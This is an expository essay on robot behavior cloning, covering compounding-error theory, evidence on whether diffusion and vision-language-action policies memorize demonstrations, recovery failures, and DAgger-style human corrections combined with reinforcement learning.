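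In simulated running tasks, adding simple noise of sufficient size worked about as well as methods that repeatedly consult the expert, and sometimes better. Zhang and colleagues conclude that repeated consultation is not necessary in theory. Their proof assumes an expert who responds immediately and consistently to the current state. A person driving a robot reacts after a delay and may find random jolts tiring, so her corrections could be less useful than the idealized expert's.

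According to the theory, demonstrations should cover varied situations, with a consistent response to each. An operator provides this when something keeps pushing the gripper off course and she always brings it back in the same way. This requirement is compatible with Sun, Zhu and Howard's finding that consistent demonstrations make better clones.

### When actions are discrete

Results are more encouraging for tasks with a limited set of distinct actions, such as moves in a board game. Simchowitz and colleagues contrast their result with that of Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra (2024), who analyzed the log-likelihood form of cloning and found that longer tasks need not be harder to imitate.

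The bound $T^2\varepsilon$ can hide this because it treats $\varepsilon$ as fixed. A recording twice as long contains twice as many examples, so the error rate may fall as the task gets longer. If doubling $T$ halves $\varepsilon$, the upper bound on the chance of a mistake anywhere in the run, $T\varepsilon$, stays the same. If every failed run also incurs the same loss regardless of length, the bound on the expected loss stays the same too.

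This reasoning assumes that the clone usually chooses exactly the same action as the demonstrator. That is possible with a short list of moves, and the assumption is also relevant to text, which language models produce from a finite vocabulary. With joint angles, an exact match is practically impossible. Simchowitz and colleagues give the example of a learner that sees $n$ exact samples of a smooth curve and can estimate the curve to within about $1/n$, yet almost never hits the exact value. If an angle of 43.01 degrees counts as a mistake when the operator chose 43, then $\varepsilon$ is 1, and the classic bound becomes $T^2$, which is more than the largest possible loss over the whole task. Rounding the angles to a grid makes exact matches possible again, but the rounding errors can also grow.

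The favorable result also assumes that the network can represent the demonstrator's policy. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) notes that this assumption often fails because robots and people differ in their bodies and in what they perceive. The clone will then make some mistakes however much data it gets, and it has to interact with the world to learn which ones are serious.

### From worst cases to coping

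These theorems show that a given method will fail on some systems, but they don't establish how many real tasks resemble those systems. So although coping requires the right response to deviations, and recordings of experts can fail to determine that response, it doesn't follow that cloned policies in general can't cope.

Errors probably compound less in shirt folding than in many other tasks, because cloth mostly stays where someone puts it. A sleeve that lies two centimeters too far left will not drift further by itself. Lazzati and colleagues note that if an arm moves almost exactly to each commanded position, the worst-case error of a single-step clone grows only with the square of the number of steps. Hugging Face's robot takes position commands, so this result may be a better guide to its behavior than the exponential ones, at least as long as the gripper doesn't drop anything.

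The theorems also concern what the data contain, whatever kind of learner uses them. A person who had only the recordings from the drifting and flipping systems couldn't tell which way to correct either, so the result no more proves that a neural network can't acquire coping than it proves that a person can't. She could work out the right correction if she pushed on the system once and watched what happened, or if she already knew how such systems behave. Simchowitz and colleagues likewise stress that their argument depends on the learner not knowing the dynamics, the rules by which actions change the situation. A network already trained on many other robots may have picked up some of this knowledge, though the theorems don't show how much.

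In *Online Imitation Learning for Stabilizing Vlasov–Poisson Plasmas* (2026), a learned controller imitates an expert controller that keeps a plasma stable, with no human skill involved. Cloning the expert's runs can make errors grow exponentially, while training on the situations the learner itself produces limits the growth to a polynomial rate. The same contrast appears with a different expert and physical system, which fits the view that the problem lies in the data.

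Still, the theorems show that closely matching the operators' actions doesn't guarantee that a clone can recover as they do. Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, tested how much of a problem this is in practice on twelve simulated tasks. He disturbed a single action by about the size of a trained policy's typical error, then compared the result with an otherwise identical run. Even when the policy could respond at every step, the deviation reliably shrank by half or more over 24 steps at only 3 to 88 of the moments tested per task, and did not at hundreds of others.

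However, the errors typically grew only in the first few steps and then leveled off. Goyal replayed recorded demonstrations of a simple lifting task with one action disturbed. When he measured over 8 steps, deviations grew fast enough to double in that time at 70% of moments, but when he measured over 24 steps, they did so at only 21%. It seems that the clones he tested had little ability to undo their deviations, but that their surroundings often kept those deviations small.

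A robot can therefore avoid compounding error even if it is bad at recovery, as long as the table and the motors damp errors enough. Goyal's measure may also miss some recoveries, because it tracks the distance from the undisturbed run. For example, a gripper that takes hold of the collar a centimeter further along can still make a neat fold without returning to its original path.

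## Whether trained clones store movements or general responses

A clone that grasps a cup where no operator ever put one may have learned how to adjust its reach to the cup's position, or it may be replaying a recorded reach that ends close enough. To find out which, several groups have compared clones' movements with their training recordings, and clones' success with that of programs that only look up recorded movements.

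### Thirty cups

Diffusion policies, a type of generative policy, typically have over 100 million adjustable numbers and learn from 50 to 200 demonstrations. Engineers keep training them even after their error on held-out recordings has begun to rise. In most of machine learning, that rise would be a sign that the network is memorizing its examples and will do badly on new ones, yet these policies work well on robots. He, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined this puzzle in *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*. When they stopped training at the lowest held-out error, the policy couldn't reproduce even the movements in its training data.

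They then recorded 30 demonstrations of grasping a cup. A motion-capture system tracked the demonstrator's hand, and the robot arm followed it. The cup stood in a different place each time, at evenly spaced positions that left out a square in the middle of the workspace. After training a diffusion policy on these recordings, they compared its movements with all 30 of them, using the similarity score

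$$S = 1 - \frac{d(r,1)}{d(1,2)} .$$

$d(r,1)$ is the average distance between the robot's movement and the closest recorded one, and $d(1,2)$ is the average distance between that recording and the second closest. If the two recordings are 20 mm apart, an exact replay of the closest one scores 1, a movement 1 mm from it scores $1 - 1/20 = 0.95$, and a movement halfway between the two scores $1 - 10/20 = 0.5$.

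With the cup at a recorded position, the scores were close to 1, as they would be for any good clone. Placing the cup between recorded positions was a more telling test. The policy closely followed one of the four nearest recordings, whereas a policy that had learned how reaching depends on position should have produced a movement in between. He and colleagues also added unfamiliar objects, changed the lighting, and replaced the fixed camera's image with a photo of a cat or a dog. The policy still produced a movement very close to a recorded grasp. When the images were unfamiliar, it tended to follow the same one or two recordings.

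The score measures how close the policy came to the recordings, not how good the grasp was. In two of seven kinds of unfamiliar scene, the policy followed the wrong recording. In the tests with the animal photos, the cup was in the same place as in a demonstration, and the robot had a wrist camera, which may have helped it pick the right grasp.

A robot that replays recorded movements can still react to its surroundings, because its policy selects a recording again after every chunk of movement. If someone moves the cup, the next chunk can come from the recording in which the cup was nearest its new position. However, *ForkCast* (2026) notes that moving an object can invalidate a chunk already under way.

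If the policy works like a lookup table, an explicit table should perform equally well. He et al. built one by training a small network to turn each recorded scene into a short code, so that altered copies of the same scene get similar codes. The program computes the code of the current scene, finds the closest stored code and returns the movement that followed it in the recording. With the cup at the recorded positions, the table and the diffusion policy both succeeded every time. The table took about 0.009 seconds to choose a movement, compared with 2.65 seconds for the diffusion policy. It could also flag scenes unlike any it had stored.

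These experiments support the view that cloned policies inherit an operator's responses in situations close to the ones she faced. They show little sign of a general skill of reaching, but 30 demonstrations may be too few. In a simpler exercise, He and colleagues trained a large diffusion model on 20 points from the outline of a star, and it reproduced those 20 points. After training on 100,000 points, it generated the whole outline.

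Prior training and the type of network matter too. A later version of the work, *Demystifying Robot Diffusion Policies*, compared three policies trained on the same data. The diffusion policy replayed recorded movements. ACT, the chunk-predicting policy introduced with ALOHA, interpolated between recorded movements but failed easily in unfamiliar scenes. GR00T, a vision-language-action model that Nvidia had pretrained on a large amount of other data, also interpolated but held up in unfamiliar scenes. In conference slides that keep the original title, He, Sznaier Camps and colleagues (2026) describe GR00T's behavior in those scenes as a mix of interpolation and memorization.

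### A task too precise for a lookup table

Pan and colleagues tested the lookup hypothesis on a harder task, hanging a tool on a frame in simulation. They built a policy that finds the five recorded situations most like the current one and averages the actions that followed, giving closer matches more weight. It never succeeded when it chose one action at a time. Its best version, which chose actions in chunks of 16, succeeded in 12% of trials. Flow-matching policies succeeded in 78% of trials and plain squared-error policies in 58%, averaged over three network designs.

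The networks must have learned something from the recordings that this simple lookup didn't capture. A better lookup might have succeeded more often, since the one Pan and colleagues built averaged five actions and had no trained network to judge which situations were alike. They also accept that a lookup table might explain success on easier tasks, such as picking up a can. Still, the gap between 12% and 78% is large, and hanging a tool probably requires many small adjustments that no single recording contains in the right combination. This is better evidence than the cup experiment that clones can learn responses rather than a stock of movements.

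Pan and colleagues tested how plausible a policy's actions were in unfamiliar situations. They pushed the simulated robot slightly off a demonstrator's path, found the nearest recorded situations, and measured how far the policy's action was from the closest weighted combination of the demonstrator's actions there. Flow-matching policies stayed closer to such combinations than squared-error policies did, even though the two kinds fitted held-out recordings about equally well. However, a policy that exactly replayed one of those nearby actions would score perfectly, so this measure can't show that a policy has gone beyond its recordings.

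### What longer training does

A policy's reliance on particular recordings can change as it trains. In *Beyond Validation Loss*, Sun, Simchowitz and Song (2026) used 1,000 simulated demonstrations of a threading task. They trained two diffusion policies on separate sets of 200 demonstrations and kept the remaining 600 for testing. At intervals during training, they gave both policies the same test observation and starting noise, and measured how much their actions differed.

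At first the policies grew more alike, although they shared no demonstrations. Each was apparently learning something about the task that didn't depend on its particular demonstrations. Later their actions drifted apart again, and each policy moved closer to its own training data. To check this, Sun, Simchowitz and Song measured how far the policy's actions were from the nearest training action, and did the same for the actions in the test demonstrations. The first distance shrank relative to the second as training went on.

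This suggests that He and colleagues and Pan and colleagues may both be partly right. A network can learn general responses first, then fit the individual recordings more closely as it trains longer on a small dataset. The second measurement makes memorization the most likely explanation for the growing differences between policies, though other causes are possible and the experiment used only one task.

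Sun, Simchowitz and Song ran a policy many times from the same starting position and checked whether it ever succeeded. They found that later policies were often more successful on average but worse in hard cases. A made-up example with two starting positions shows how average success can differ from success in at least one run.

1. Early in training, the policy succeeds in 90% of attempts from the easy position and 10% from the hard one, an average of 50%.
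2. In 32 attempts, it almost certainly succeeds at least once from the easy position. From the hard one, the chance is $1 - 0.9^{32}$, or about 97%.
3. Later, the policy succeeds in 100% of attempts from the easy position and 2% from the hard one, so the average has risen to 51%.
4. The chance of any success in 32 attempts from the hard position has fallen to $1 - 0.98^{32}$, or about 48%.

The researchers saw the same pattern when they trained the much larger π0.5 on 65 simulated household tasks with 100 demonstrations each. In the diffusion policies they examined, errors on held-out data grew most for scenes with few similar recordings. Longer training can therefore make a clone more reliable in situations like those the operators demonstrated but less able to handle others, and the average success rate does not show this loss.

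### Large policies in altered scenes

Most of the evidence so far comes from small policies trained on a single task. *How Much of Your VLA is kNN* (Grachev, LaRocque and Moured, 2026) compares nine publicly available vision-language-action models with a lookup program on LIBERO, a widely used simulated benchmark in which a robot arm follows written instructions to move household objects. The program stores about 137,000 moments from the demonstrations. For each new scene, it finds 13 similar moments, each from a different demonstration, and blends the movements that followed.

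They also ran all the policies on versions of the tasks with changes to things such as the camera angle, the robot's starting position, the object layout or the wording of the instruction. The table shows the lookup program and four of the nine models.

| Policy | Success on original tasks | Success on altered tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup program | 91.7% | 82.4% |
| π0.5 | 97.7% | 85.5% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 94.9% | 80.2% |
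| X-VLA | 94.5% | 64.5% |
| π0-FAST | 90.6% | 25.7% |

When the scenes changed, the lookup program's success rate fell less than that of any of the nine models, and only two models did better on the altered tasks. So a high score on LIBERO, even with the alterations, doesn't require a general skill. Grachev and colleagues point out that the benchmark has many demonstrations for each task and that the alterations mostly leave the required movement unchanged. To pass, a policy has to recognize a familiar situation despite its changed appearance and then do roughly what the demonstrator did. This reproduces part of how the demonstrator responds, and it takes much more than repeating joint angles. The program's success on the original tasks fell to 78.6% when it copied only the most similar moment, and to 57.2% when it compared raw pixels instead of features from a trained vision network.

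A policy may match a lookup program's success by other means, so Grachev and colleagues also compared the movements. For five of eight models, the action chunks were closer to what the lookup program would have done than held-out demonstrations were. All eight models also stayed closer to some recorded chunk than held-out demonstrations did. These results fit memorization, but they also fit a network that has learned the general response, because demonstrators vary from one attempt to the next and such a network would stay near the average of what they do.

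Some of the models seem to contain useful information that they don't use when producing actions. Grachev and colleagues ran a lookup program that measured similarity by the activity inside each model's own vision-language network. For π0-FAST, it succeeded on 74.0% of the altered tasks, nearly three times the success rate of the full model. The network had kept enough information to match the altered scene to a suitable demonstration, but the part that produces actions did not use it.

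Models do worse on tests that require a different movement. In *Retrieve, Don't Retrain* (2026), a policy trained only on opening a cabinet repeated that motion on a real robot when it was given other tasks. It succeeded in one of ten attempts at placing a bottle and in none of ten at closing the cabinet. Training on a single task gave the policy little basis for learning that different instructions call for different movements. A version that could also use recordings of a human hand doing the new tasks succeeded in 80% of attempts at placing the bottle and 30% at closing the cabinet, without further training. It could evidently follow a movement it had not trained on when it had an example.

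*Boosting Vision-Language-Action Finetuning with Feasible Action Neighborhood Prior* (2026) shows simulated runs in which someone has moved the plate where the robot should put a bowl. The OpenVLA model fails in these runs when trained in the ordinary way but succeeds when trained with the paper's method. These are selected examples, so they show that such failures happen but not how often. Cases like π0.7, which folded shirts on arms for which no one had recorded any folding, also deserve weight. Neither result rules out general responses in large policies, but LIBERO scores alone can't establish them.

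### After a failed grasp

A policy can recognize a scene under new lighting and still be unable to recover from its own mistake. In *RePO-VLA*, Liufu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested recovery in simulation with π0.5, which they had trained only on successful demonstrations. They held the robot's gripper open for about a second just as it began to grasp an object, so the robot had to retry the grasp.

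Across ten two-armed tasks in tidy scenes, average success fell from 27.4% without the interference to 15.0% with it. Success at putting a can in a basket fell from 30% to 0%, and at lifting a pot from 28% to 6%. Success stayed about the same at opening a laptop and pressing a stapler, which probably don't need a firm grip. The policy almost never managed to grasp again in tasks that required it.

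Liufu and colleagues also tried four tasks on real robot arms. When a person interfered once per trial, by moving the object, getting in the robot's way or making something slip, success fell from 25% to 20% for π0.5 and from 27.5% to 12.5% for its predecessor π0. With only ten trials per task, these differences could easily be due to chance, and π0.5 did better at tidying a desk with interference than without it. Both policies failed too often without interference for the trials to be a good test of recovery.

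Policies can also get stuck repeating a failing motion. Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026) note this in *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* and point out that policies usually take in only a short history of observations. Suppose a gripper closes just to the right of a sleeve, rises empty and returns to its starting position. The images may now look almost the same as before the attempt. If the policy has no record of the attempt, nothing will make it act differently except any randomness in how it computes its actions. A person would remember the miss and reach a little further to the left.

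These failures are evidence against the idea that a policy learns to recover from mistakes just by copying successful demonstrations. They fit the theory of compounding error, since the recordings contained few or no second attempts. A clone could fail this way even if it had learned the operators' first attempts very well.

### Pauses, speed and habits

A clone can also pick up operators' habits that don't help with the task. Lazzati and colleagues' delayed policies learned to wait at a drawer handle as their demonstrators had. In Beijing, Zheng Zheng noticed that a trained robot had picked up the habit of closing the gripper on nothing. But the diffusion policy of He and colleagues paused between chunks of actions because the computer needed time to work out the next one.

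A clone should inherit its operators' slowness almost automatically. Each recorded action specifies where the arm should be a thirtieth of a second later, so a network trained on slow movements learns to output slow movements, even if the operators slowed down to be careful and the robot doesn't need to. Hugging Face's shirt project is at least consistent with this, since its best policy took somewhat longer on a crumpled shirt than the operators' average episode lasted. Engineers could speed up the robot's actions, but the arm would then lag further behind its commands, which would change how hard it pressed on things.

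Evidence is mixed on whether clones reproduce the variety of routes in their training data. In a simulated kitchen, demonstrators did a set of chores in various orders. Pan and colleagues ran each trained policy 1,000 times and found a similar variety of orders in all of them, even in policies that use no randomness. Small differences in the starting scene were apparently enough to send a policy down one demonstrated route or another. In another task, a robot had to push a T-shaped block and could go round either side. When it started from a position where both sides were equally good, all the movements sampled from a flow-matching policy went to the same side. Both tests show that clones reproduce routes from the data, but neither identified individual demonstrators, so they don't show that a clone takes after a particular person.

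Such traits mostly affect how the movement looks. But a pause may also be part of a response if the operator was waiting for something, such as a sleeve to stop swinging. To test whether the robot learned that response, an experimenter could keep the sleeve swinging longer and see whether the robot waits longer too.

### Cues that only accompany the right action

A clone can match its operators' recorded actions while responding to the wrong thing. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), by Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine, illustrates this problem with a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A network trained on images that include the dashboard can predict braking from the light and may never learn to respond to pedestrians. It will fit the recordings better than a network trained without the dashboard in view, but drive worse, because when it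 is in control the light stays off until it brakes.

A folding robot might similarly close its gripper because its arm has stopped, as operators' arms usually did just before a grasp, rather than because there is cloth between the jaws. Giving the policy a longer history could make this worse. An operator's movement hardly changes from one thirtieth of a second to the next, so a network given the arm's recent movements can predict the next action quite well without using information about the cloth.

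Liufu and colleagues think that recordings of recoveries carry the same risk, because each contains a mistake followed by its correction, and a network may learn to treat the mistake as the cue for the correction. When they added whole recoveries to the training data for folding a towel, the policy never succeeded, even without interference. When they cut out the mistakes first, it succeeded in 40% of trials, the same as with successful demonstrations alone. However, their policy receives input from only one moment at a time, so the simpler explanation is that it copied the mistakes along with everything else.

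A policy can complete some LIBERO tasks without using the written instruction. When Grachev and colleagues made their lookup program ignore the instruction, it still succeeded in 99.6% of trials in one group of ten tasks, because the arrangement of objects was enough to identify the task. In another group, where the arrangement did not indicate the goal, success dropped to 8.8%. A network trained on the first group could therefore score almost perfectly without learning to follow instructions. Grachev and colleagues also cite a related benchmark, LIBERO-PRO (2025), in which some policies kept repeating memorized movements after testers changed the objects or the instruction.

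## What DAgger and other teaching by correction add

Policies cloned only from successful demonstrations are bad at trying again after a failure, partly because their operators rarely had to. The obvious remedy is to let the robot make mistakes and have a person show it what to do next. DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) turned this idea into an algorithm in 2011, and roboticists still build on it.

### The DAgger loop

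DAgger alternates between running the current policy and asking an expert what she would have done. Ross and colleagues write it as a short loop:

1. Start with an empty dataset $D$ and any policy $\hat\pi_1$.
2. In round $i$, run the robot on a mixture of expert and policy, $\pi_i = \beta_i \pi^* + (1-\beta_i)\hat\pi_i$. At each step the expert $\pi^*$ chooses the action with probability $\beta_i$, and otherwise the policy does.
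3. Let this mixture drive for several runs of $T$ steps, and note every situation $s$ that comes up.
4. Pair each situation with the action the expert would take there, $\pi^*(s)$, whatever the robot actually did.
5. Add these pairs to $D$ and keep all the old ones.
6. Train the next policy, $\hat\pi_{i+1}$, on the whole of $D$.
7. After $N$ rounds, return the policy that does best on a validation test.

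Usually $\beta_1 = 1$, so the expert is in full control in the first round and the first policy is an ordinary clone. Setting $\beta_i$ to 0 from then on, so that the policy is always in control, often works best. The expert can be a person or a program. Ross and colleagues used a human player for a kart-racing game and a planning program for Super Mario Bros.

The training is still behavior cloning, but the examples now come from situations the policy itself gets into. Suppose the first policy cloned from an expert folding shirts tends to grip too little cloth. In the second round the sleeve slips out several times, and each time the expert indicates that she would open the gripper and reach a centimeter further. The next policy learns from these examples of slipped sleeves. It may now get far enough to make a new mistake with the collar, which the expert will correct in the following round.

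### What one mistake costs

Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that the policy disagrees with the expert, averaged over the situations the policy itself reaches. Let $u$ be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right after. The proof uses hypothetical runs in which the policy acts for a while and the expert then finishes.

1. If the expert drives from the start, the expected cost is $J(\pi^*)$.
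2. Now let the policy drive for one step more before the expert takes over. If it does what she would have done, the cost stays the same. If it doesn't, the cost rises by at most $u$. On average, each extra step therefore adds at most $u\varepsilon$.
3. After $T$ such extensions the policy drives the whole run, and the cost has risen by at most $uT\varepsilon$.

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon$$

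With $T = 200$, $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $u = 5$, DAgger's extra cost is at most $5 \times 200 \times 0.001 = 1$, while the $T^2\varepsilon$ bound for plain cloning is 40. The comparison slightly favors DAgger, because its $\varepsilon$ measures mistakes in situations the policy itself creates, and reducing those mistakes takes the rounds of questioning. DAgger's full guarantee also adds a constant that doesn't grow with $T$.

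The value of $u$ depends on what the expert can repair. If a sleeve slips and she can regrip it in five steps, $u$ is about 5. If the robot knocks a glass off the table, no one can undo it, and $u$ may be as large as the number of steps left. With $u = 200$, the bound returns to 40. The guarantee therefore depends on the expert's ability to recover, and DAgger can at best pass on recoveries she can already make with this robot. If she can't free a tangled sleeve with two-jawed grippers, collecting more corrections from her won't teach the policy to do it.

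The result can guide work with large networks, but it isn't guaranteed to hold for them. The proof assumes a strongly convex training error, roughly one with a single valley, which a deep network doesn't have. It also requires on the order of $uT$ rounds, about a thousand in this example, while robot teams often stop after two or three.

### Correcting a robot someone else is driving

A planning program can easily identify the right action for any situation, but a person who isn't in control finds this much harder. Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues (2012) discovered this in *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments*, when they taught a small quadcopter to fly between trees. The drone flew forward at a fixed speed, and the policy used a single camera to decide how fast to move left or right. The human pilot avoided trees early, so the demonstrations mostly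 showed straight flight with trees off to the side. The first policy sometimes flew at a large tree in plain view, getting closer than the pilot ever had. It then needed a hard turn that the recordings didn't contain.

In later rounds the policy flew the drone while the pilot moved a joystick to indicate the right command, which the computer recorded but did not carry out. The pilot often steered too hard, because pilots normally ease off when they see the drone respond, and here it did not respond to the joystick. The researchers added a line to the video that slid sideways with the joystick and showed roughly where the drone would have gone. The pilot also reacted late, because the drone's turns were hard to anticipate, so the researchers let the pilot label the video afterwards at a third of its speed. To avoid crashes, the pilot could take over or force a landing, which kept the most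 dangerous situations out of the data.

Dreyfus would probably not have been surprised by the oversteering. If a skilled person gets an action right by adjusting it as the situation changes, she will show less skill when asked for the action by itself than when she is doing the task.

Even so, the method worked fairly well. After three rounds the drone got through all eleven indoor obstacle layouts without help. In a park it flew about 50 meters between failures, compared with over 220 for the pilot, and in a dense forest it flew about 40, compared with about 80. In the park, 29% of the failures came from the camera's narrow view. Typically the drone swerved past one tree, then turned back to avoid another and hit the first, which was no longer in view. More answers from the pilot could hardly have fixed this, because the policy had no memory of earlier images.

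### Taking over, rewinding and adding noise

Letting the expert and the policy take turns at the controls is no easier. According to *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (Wang and Kantor, 2026), the constant switching makes the robot oscillate and feel unintuitive to drive. Many teams therefore use human-gated DAgger, in which the operator watches, takes over when she thinks the robot needs help, and hands back control when it's safe. Her corrections are better because the robot responds to her, but the longer she drives, the further the recording gets from situations the policy would have reached.

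The handover can also contaminate the data. *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (Zhu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with two robot hands with twenty joints each. If the operator's fingers are in a different position from the robot's when she takes over, the robot's hand jumps. The recording then begins with her matching the robot's pose rather than fixing the mistake. The system shows her both poses before she takes over and blends from the policy's command to hers over two seconds.

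It also stores the last five seconds of the robot's positions, so the operator can send the robot back to a moment before things went wrong. Her correction then starts near the cause of the trouble instead of where she noticed it. But rewinding moves only the robot, so a marker that has slipped between its fingers stays slipped. For this reason, Zhu and colleagues couldn't use corrections for turning a marker in one hand.

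Noise injection, the method Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues studied, leaves the expert in control and makes the robot err on purpose. An older version called DART, which Wang and Kantor describe, fits the noise to the policy's own errors by averaging

$$\hat\Sigma = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} \big(\pi_\theta(s_t) - \pi^*(s_t)\big)\big(\pi_\theta(s_t) - \pi^*(s_t)\big)^{\top}.$$

If the policy typically misses by 4 mm sideways and 1 mm vertically, and the two errors are unrelated, this matrix has 16 and 1 on its diagonal. The noise is then four times as large sideways as vertically, and the expert mostly demonstrates how to correct sideways errors. The drawback is that she has to drive the robot with noise added to its movements while someone tunes the noise's overall strength.

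Wang and Kantor avoid this by letting the expert drive normally. Afterwards, they estimate the noise from the policy's predictions, move the recorded situations off course in software and compute movements that lead back. In simulated reaching tasks, this worked as well as using the best noise level that a search could find. The expert was a planning program, so no person was involved. A policy can therefore learn useful recoveries that no one performed, and it would be odd to say it inherited those from an operator.

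### Folding boxes, clothes and markers

Allshire and colleagues tried human-gated correction on folding a cardboard box. Their general policy never folded the box. They recorded ten more hours of demonstrations under strict rules about how to fold, but the retrained policy still scored only 24%. It seemed to have the overall sequence right but failed at the small adjustments in between, so they switched from recording complete folds to recording operators taking over when the robot struggled. Each round took 1 to 1.5 hours. Operators controlled the robot for about 30% of the first round and 15% of the second, which suggests that the robot needed less help, though operators may also have become more patient. Allshire and colleagues consider these corrections crucial to the final policy's performance.

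Mixing the interventions with other data gave better results than adding interventions alone. Each training batch was 80% earlier data, 10% new interventions and 10% the parts of the new runs that the policy drove. One reason mixing helped was that the demonstrations were recorded inside a white enclosure and the interventions outside it, so a network trained on the interventions alone could learn to respond to the background instead of the state of the box.

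*Learning to Fold* (Larchenko, 2026) describes a similar case, a clothes-folding entry that came first of 62 teams in the simulated round of the LeHome Challenge, a robot competition, and second in the final on real robots. The organizers' 500 real demonstrations showed only clean, successful folds, and Larchenko writes that recovery data is the one thing such a set can't provide. To collect this data, Larchenko let the robot fold, took over as soon as it began to fail, and handed back control after the fix. Training gave the human corrections the most weight, and reduced the weight of the robot's own actions to zero over the five seconds before each takeover.

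Zhu and colleagues compared corrections with the same number of extra demonstrations. A policy trained on 200 demonstrations of passing a marker from one robot hand to the other succeeded in 10% of 20 trials. After 50 corrections it succeeded in 65%, and after 50 more in 70%. Across the four tasks that allowed corrections, policies trained partly on corrections beat policies trained on the same total number of recordings, all of them demonstrations. However, 100 corrections took about 3.9 hours of a person's time and 100 demonstrations took about 2, so part of the advantage came from extra work.

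These projects support the theory that clones of clean demonstrations fall short mainly because they lack examples of recovery, though none of the projects isolates the effect perfectly. Larchenko calls the account an engineering case study and made few controlled comparisons. Larchenko also now thinks some of the effort on hard starting positions was wasted, because the final mostly used easier ones.

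### When people step in

Most methods assume that a person intervenes because the robot has just done something wrong and that she then does the right thing. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with eight people who supervised simulated robots on three tasks. To judge every moment at which someone took over, the researchers trained a separate reference policy for each task, along with a value function $V(s)$, which estimates how good the situation $s$ is for completing the task.

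The robot's actions just before a takeover were hardly worse than its actions at other times. What differed was the recent trend. People tended to step in when the value had stopped rising or had begun to fall, that is, when

$$V(s_t) - V(s_{t-k}) < \delta$$

for some number of steps $k$ and some small threshold $\delta$. If the value was 0.50 a little while ago and is 0.51 now, with a threshold of 0.05, the robot has stalled and an intervention is likely. Simulated supervisors who followed this rule ranked six learning methods in the same order as real people did, which simpler models of intervention failed to do.

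Corrections come late and depend on what happened earlier. A supervisor who sees the gripper miss the sleeve may wait, then take over after the third miss. A policy with no memory of the earlier misses can't learn why she took over at that point. Allshire and colleagues address one version of this problem, which arises when an operator hands back control. They give the policy her last few actions. The image of a half-folded box may not show whether to retry a flap or go on to the next one, but her last movement often does.

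The corrections were also less useful for completing the task, as measured by the reference value function, than people's own full demonstrations or the reference policy. Sometimes they followed a different plan from the trained policy's, such as grasping an object from the left when the policy grasped it from the right. A person may care about other things, such as not scraping the table, but it is still risky to treat every correction as an example of how to do the task well.

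Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore use corrections as hints about what to try. Their method gives a bonus to the actions a person takes during an intervention, and learns from the task's reward whether those actions are good. It keeps the bonus from spreading to the moments before the intervention. Otherwise the robot could learn to get into trouble, because trouble leads a person to intervene and the person's actions earn the bonus.

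### Learning from reward

Roboticists increasingly add reinforcement learning after cloning, so that the robot also learns from scores for its own attempts. π*0.6, which Physical Intelligence released in 2025, learns from demonstrations, human interventions and the robot's own attempts. Training labels each action by its advantage, which is how much better or worse the result was than the model had predicted. When the robot is working, engineers set this label to "good", so the policy produces the kind of action that went better than predicted.

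Larchenko combined this recipe with a second technique, which shows the network good actions more often. In training, the chance of drawing a recorded moment with advantage $A$ is proportional to $e^{A}$, with $A$ limited to values between $-2$ and $2$. A moment with an advantage of 1 is drawn $e^{2}$ (about 7.4) times as often as one with an advantage of $-1$. In the simulated round, the organizers' software supplied the success signal by measuring distances between marked points on the garment. For example, two sleeves might have to end up close together while two other points stayed apart.

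The same network learned to predict from the camera images whether the current attempt would succeed. If the predicted probability of success rose to 0.6 and then dropped to 0.45, the software marked the moment as a likely failure and saved it for later practice. The software also generated two or three candidate movements at each step and chose the one with the best predicted outcome.

The final simulated policy succeeded in 79.6% of folds, but Larchenko found that reinforcement learning mostly refined movements the policy could already make. Once a garment was in a bad state, the robot usually failed. Random variations large enough to produce new movements tended to produce useless ones. Human intervention on the real robot remained the only reliable source of recoveries.

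Zhu and colleagues had more success. They froze the corrected policy and trained a small second network to adjust its actions within limits. After each attempt, an operator recorded $-1$ for a failure or 0 for a success. The table shows the robot's success rate at each stage.

| Training so far | Passing a marker between hands | Turning a marker in one hand |
|---|---|---|
| 200 demonstrations | 10% | 50% |
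| 50 corrections added | 65% | Not possible |
| 100 corrections added | 70% | Not possible |
| Reinforcement learning added | 100% | 100% |

Reinforcement learning took 150 attempts at passing the marker and 100 at turning it. The robot began to regrasp the marker and catch errors early, which Zhu and colleagues had not seen in trials of the frozen policy. The 100% success rate is uncertain because each result comes from only 20 trials, and a policy that fails one time in ten would pass all 20 about 12% of the time. The recorded corrections may have included similar regrasps, at least for passing the marker. But no one had recorded corrections for turning it, so the improvement there must have come from the robot's own attempts.

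The two projects may have had different results because they searched for new actions in different ways. Larchenko's training favors the better actions among those the policy already produces. Zhu and colleagues tried out adjustments and kept the ones that worked, but they tried only adjustments that combined the finger joints in ways found in recordings of human and teleoperated hands. This limited the search to sensible hand movements. When they let the search vary each joint separately, success ended at 80% for passing the marker and stayed at 50% for turning it.

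### Do enough corrections add up to coping?

One could conclude from these results that coping is just a large set of responses, and that corrections supply the ones the demonstrations leave out. This is more plausible for DAgger than for plain cloning, because the corrections only have to cover what this policy does to a shirt, not everything that could happen to it. If a robot goes wrong in a few dozen typical ways, a few hundred corrections may be enough.

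The way people correct robots counts against this view, because the right response often depends on what has already happened as well as on the current situation. For example, a third missed grasp calls for a different response from the first. Giving the policy a memory helps only partly, because corrections, like demonstrations, cover few of the possible histories.

I think the corrections needn't cover every history, because networks generalize. But relying on generalization means giving up the idea that coping is a set of responses someone could fill in. How well the robot copes with a stiff new fabric then depends on how the network generalizes from its corrections, as well as on how many it has had. For a fixed task with familiar mistakes, filling in responses may still provide all the recovery the robot needs.

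### Does the standard stay with the human?

In human-gated DAgger, the operator decides when the robot has gone wrong, how to correct it and when it has recovered. Her decisions enter the training data as more actions for the robot to copy. On this view, the robot is given the right actions but never learns to check its own behavior for mistakes.

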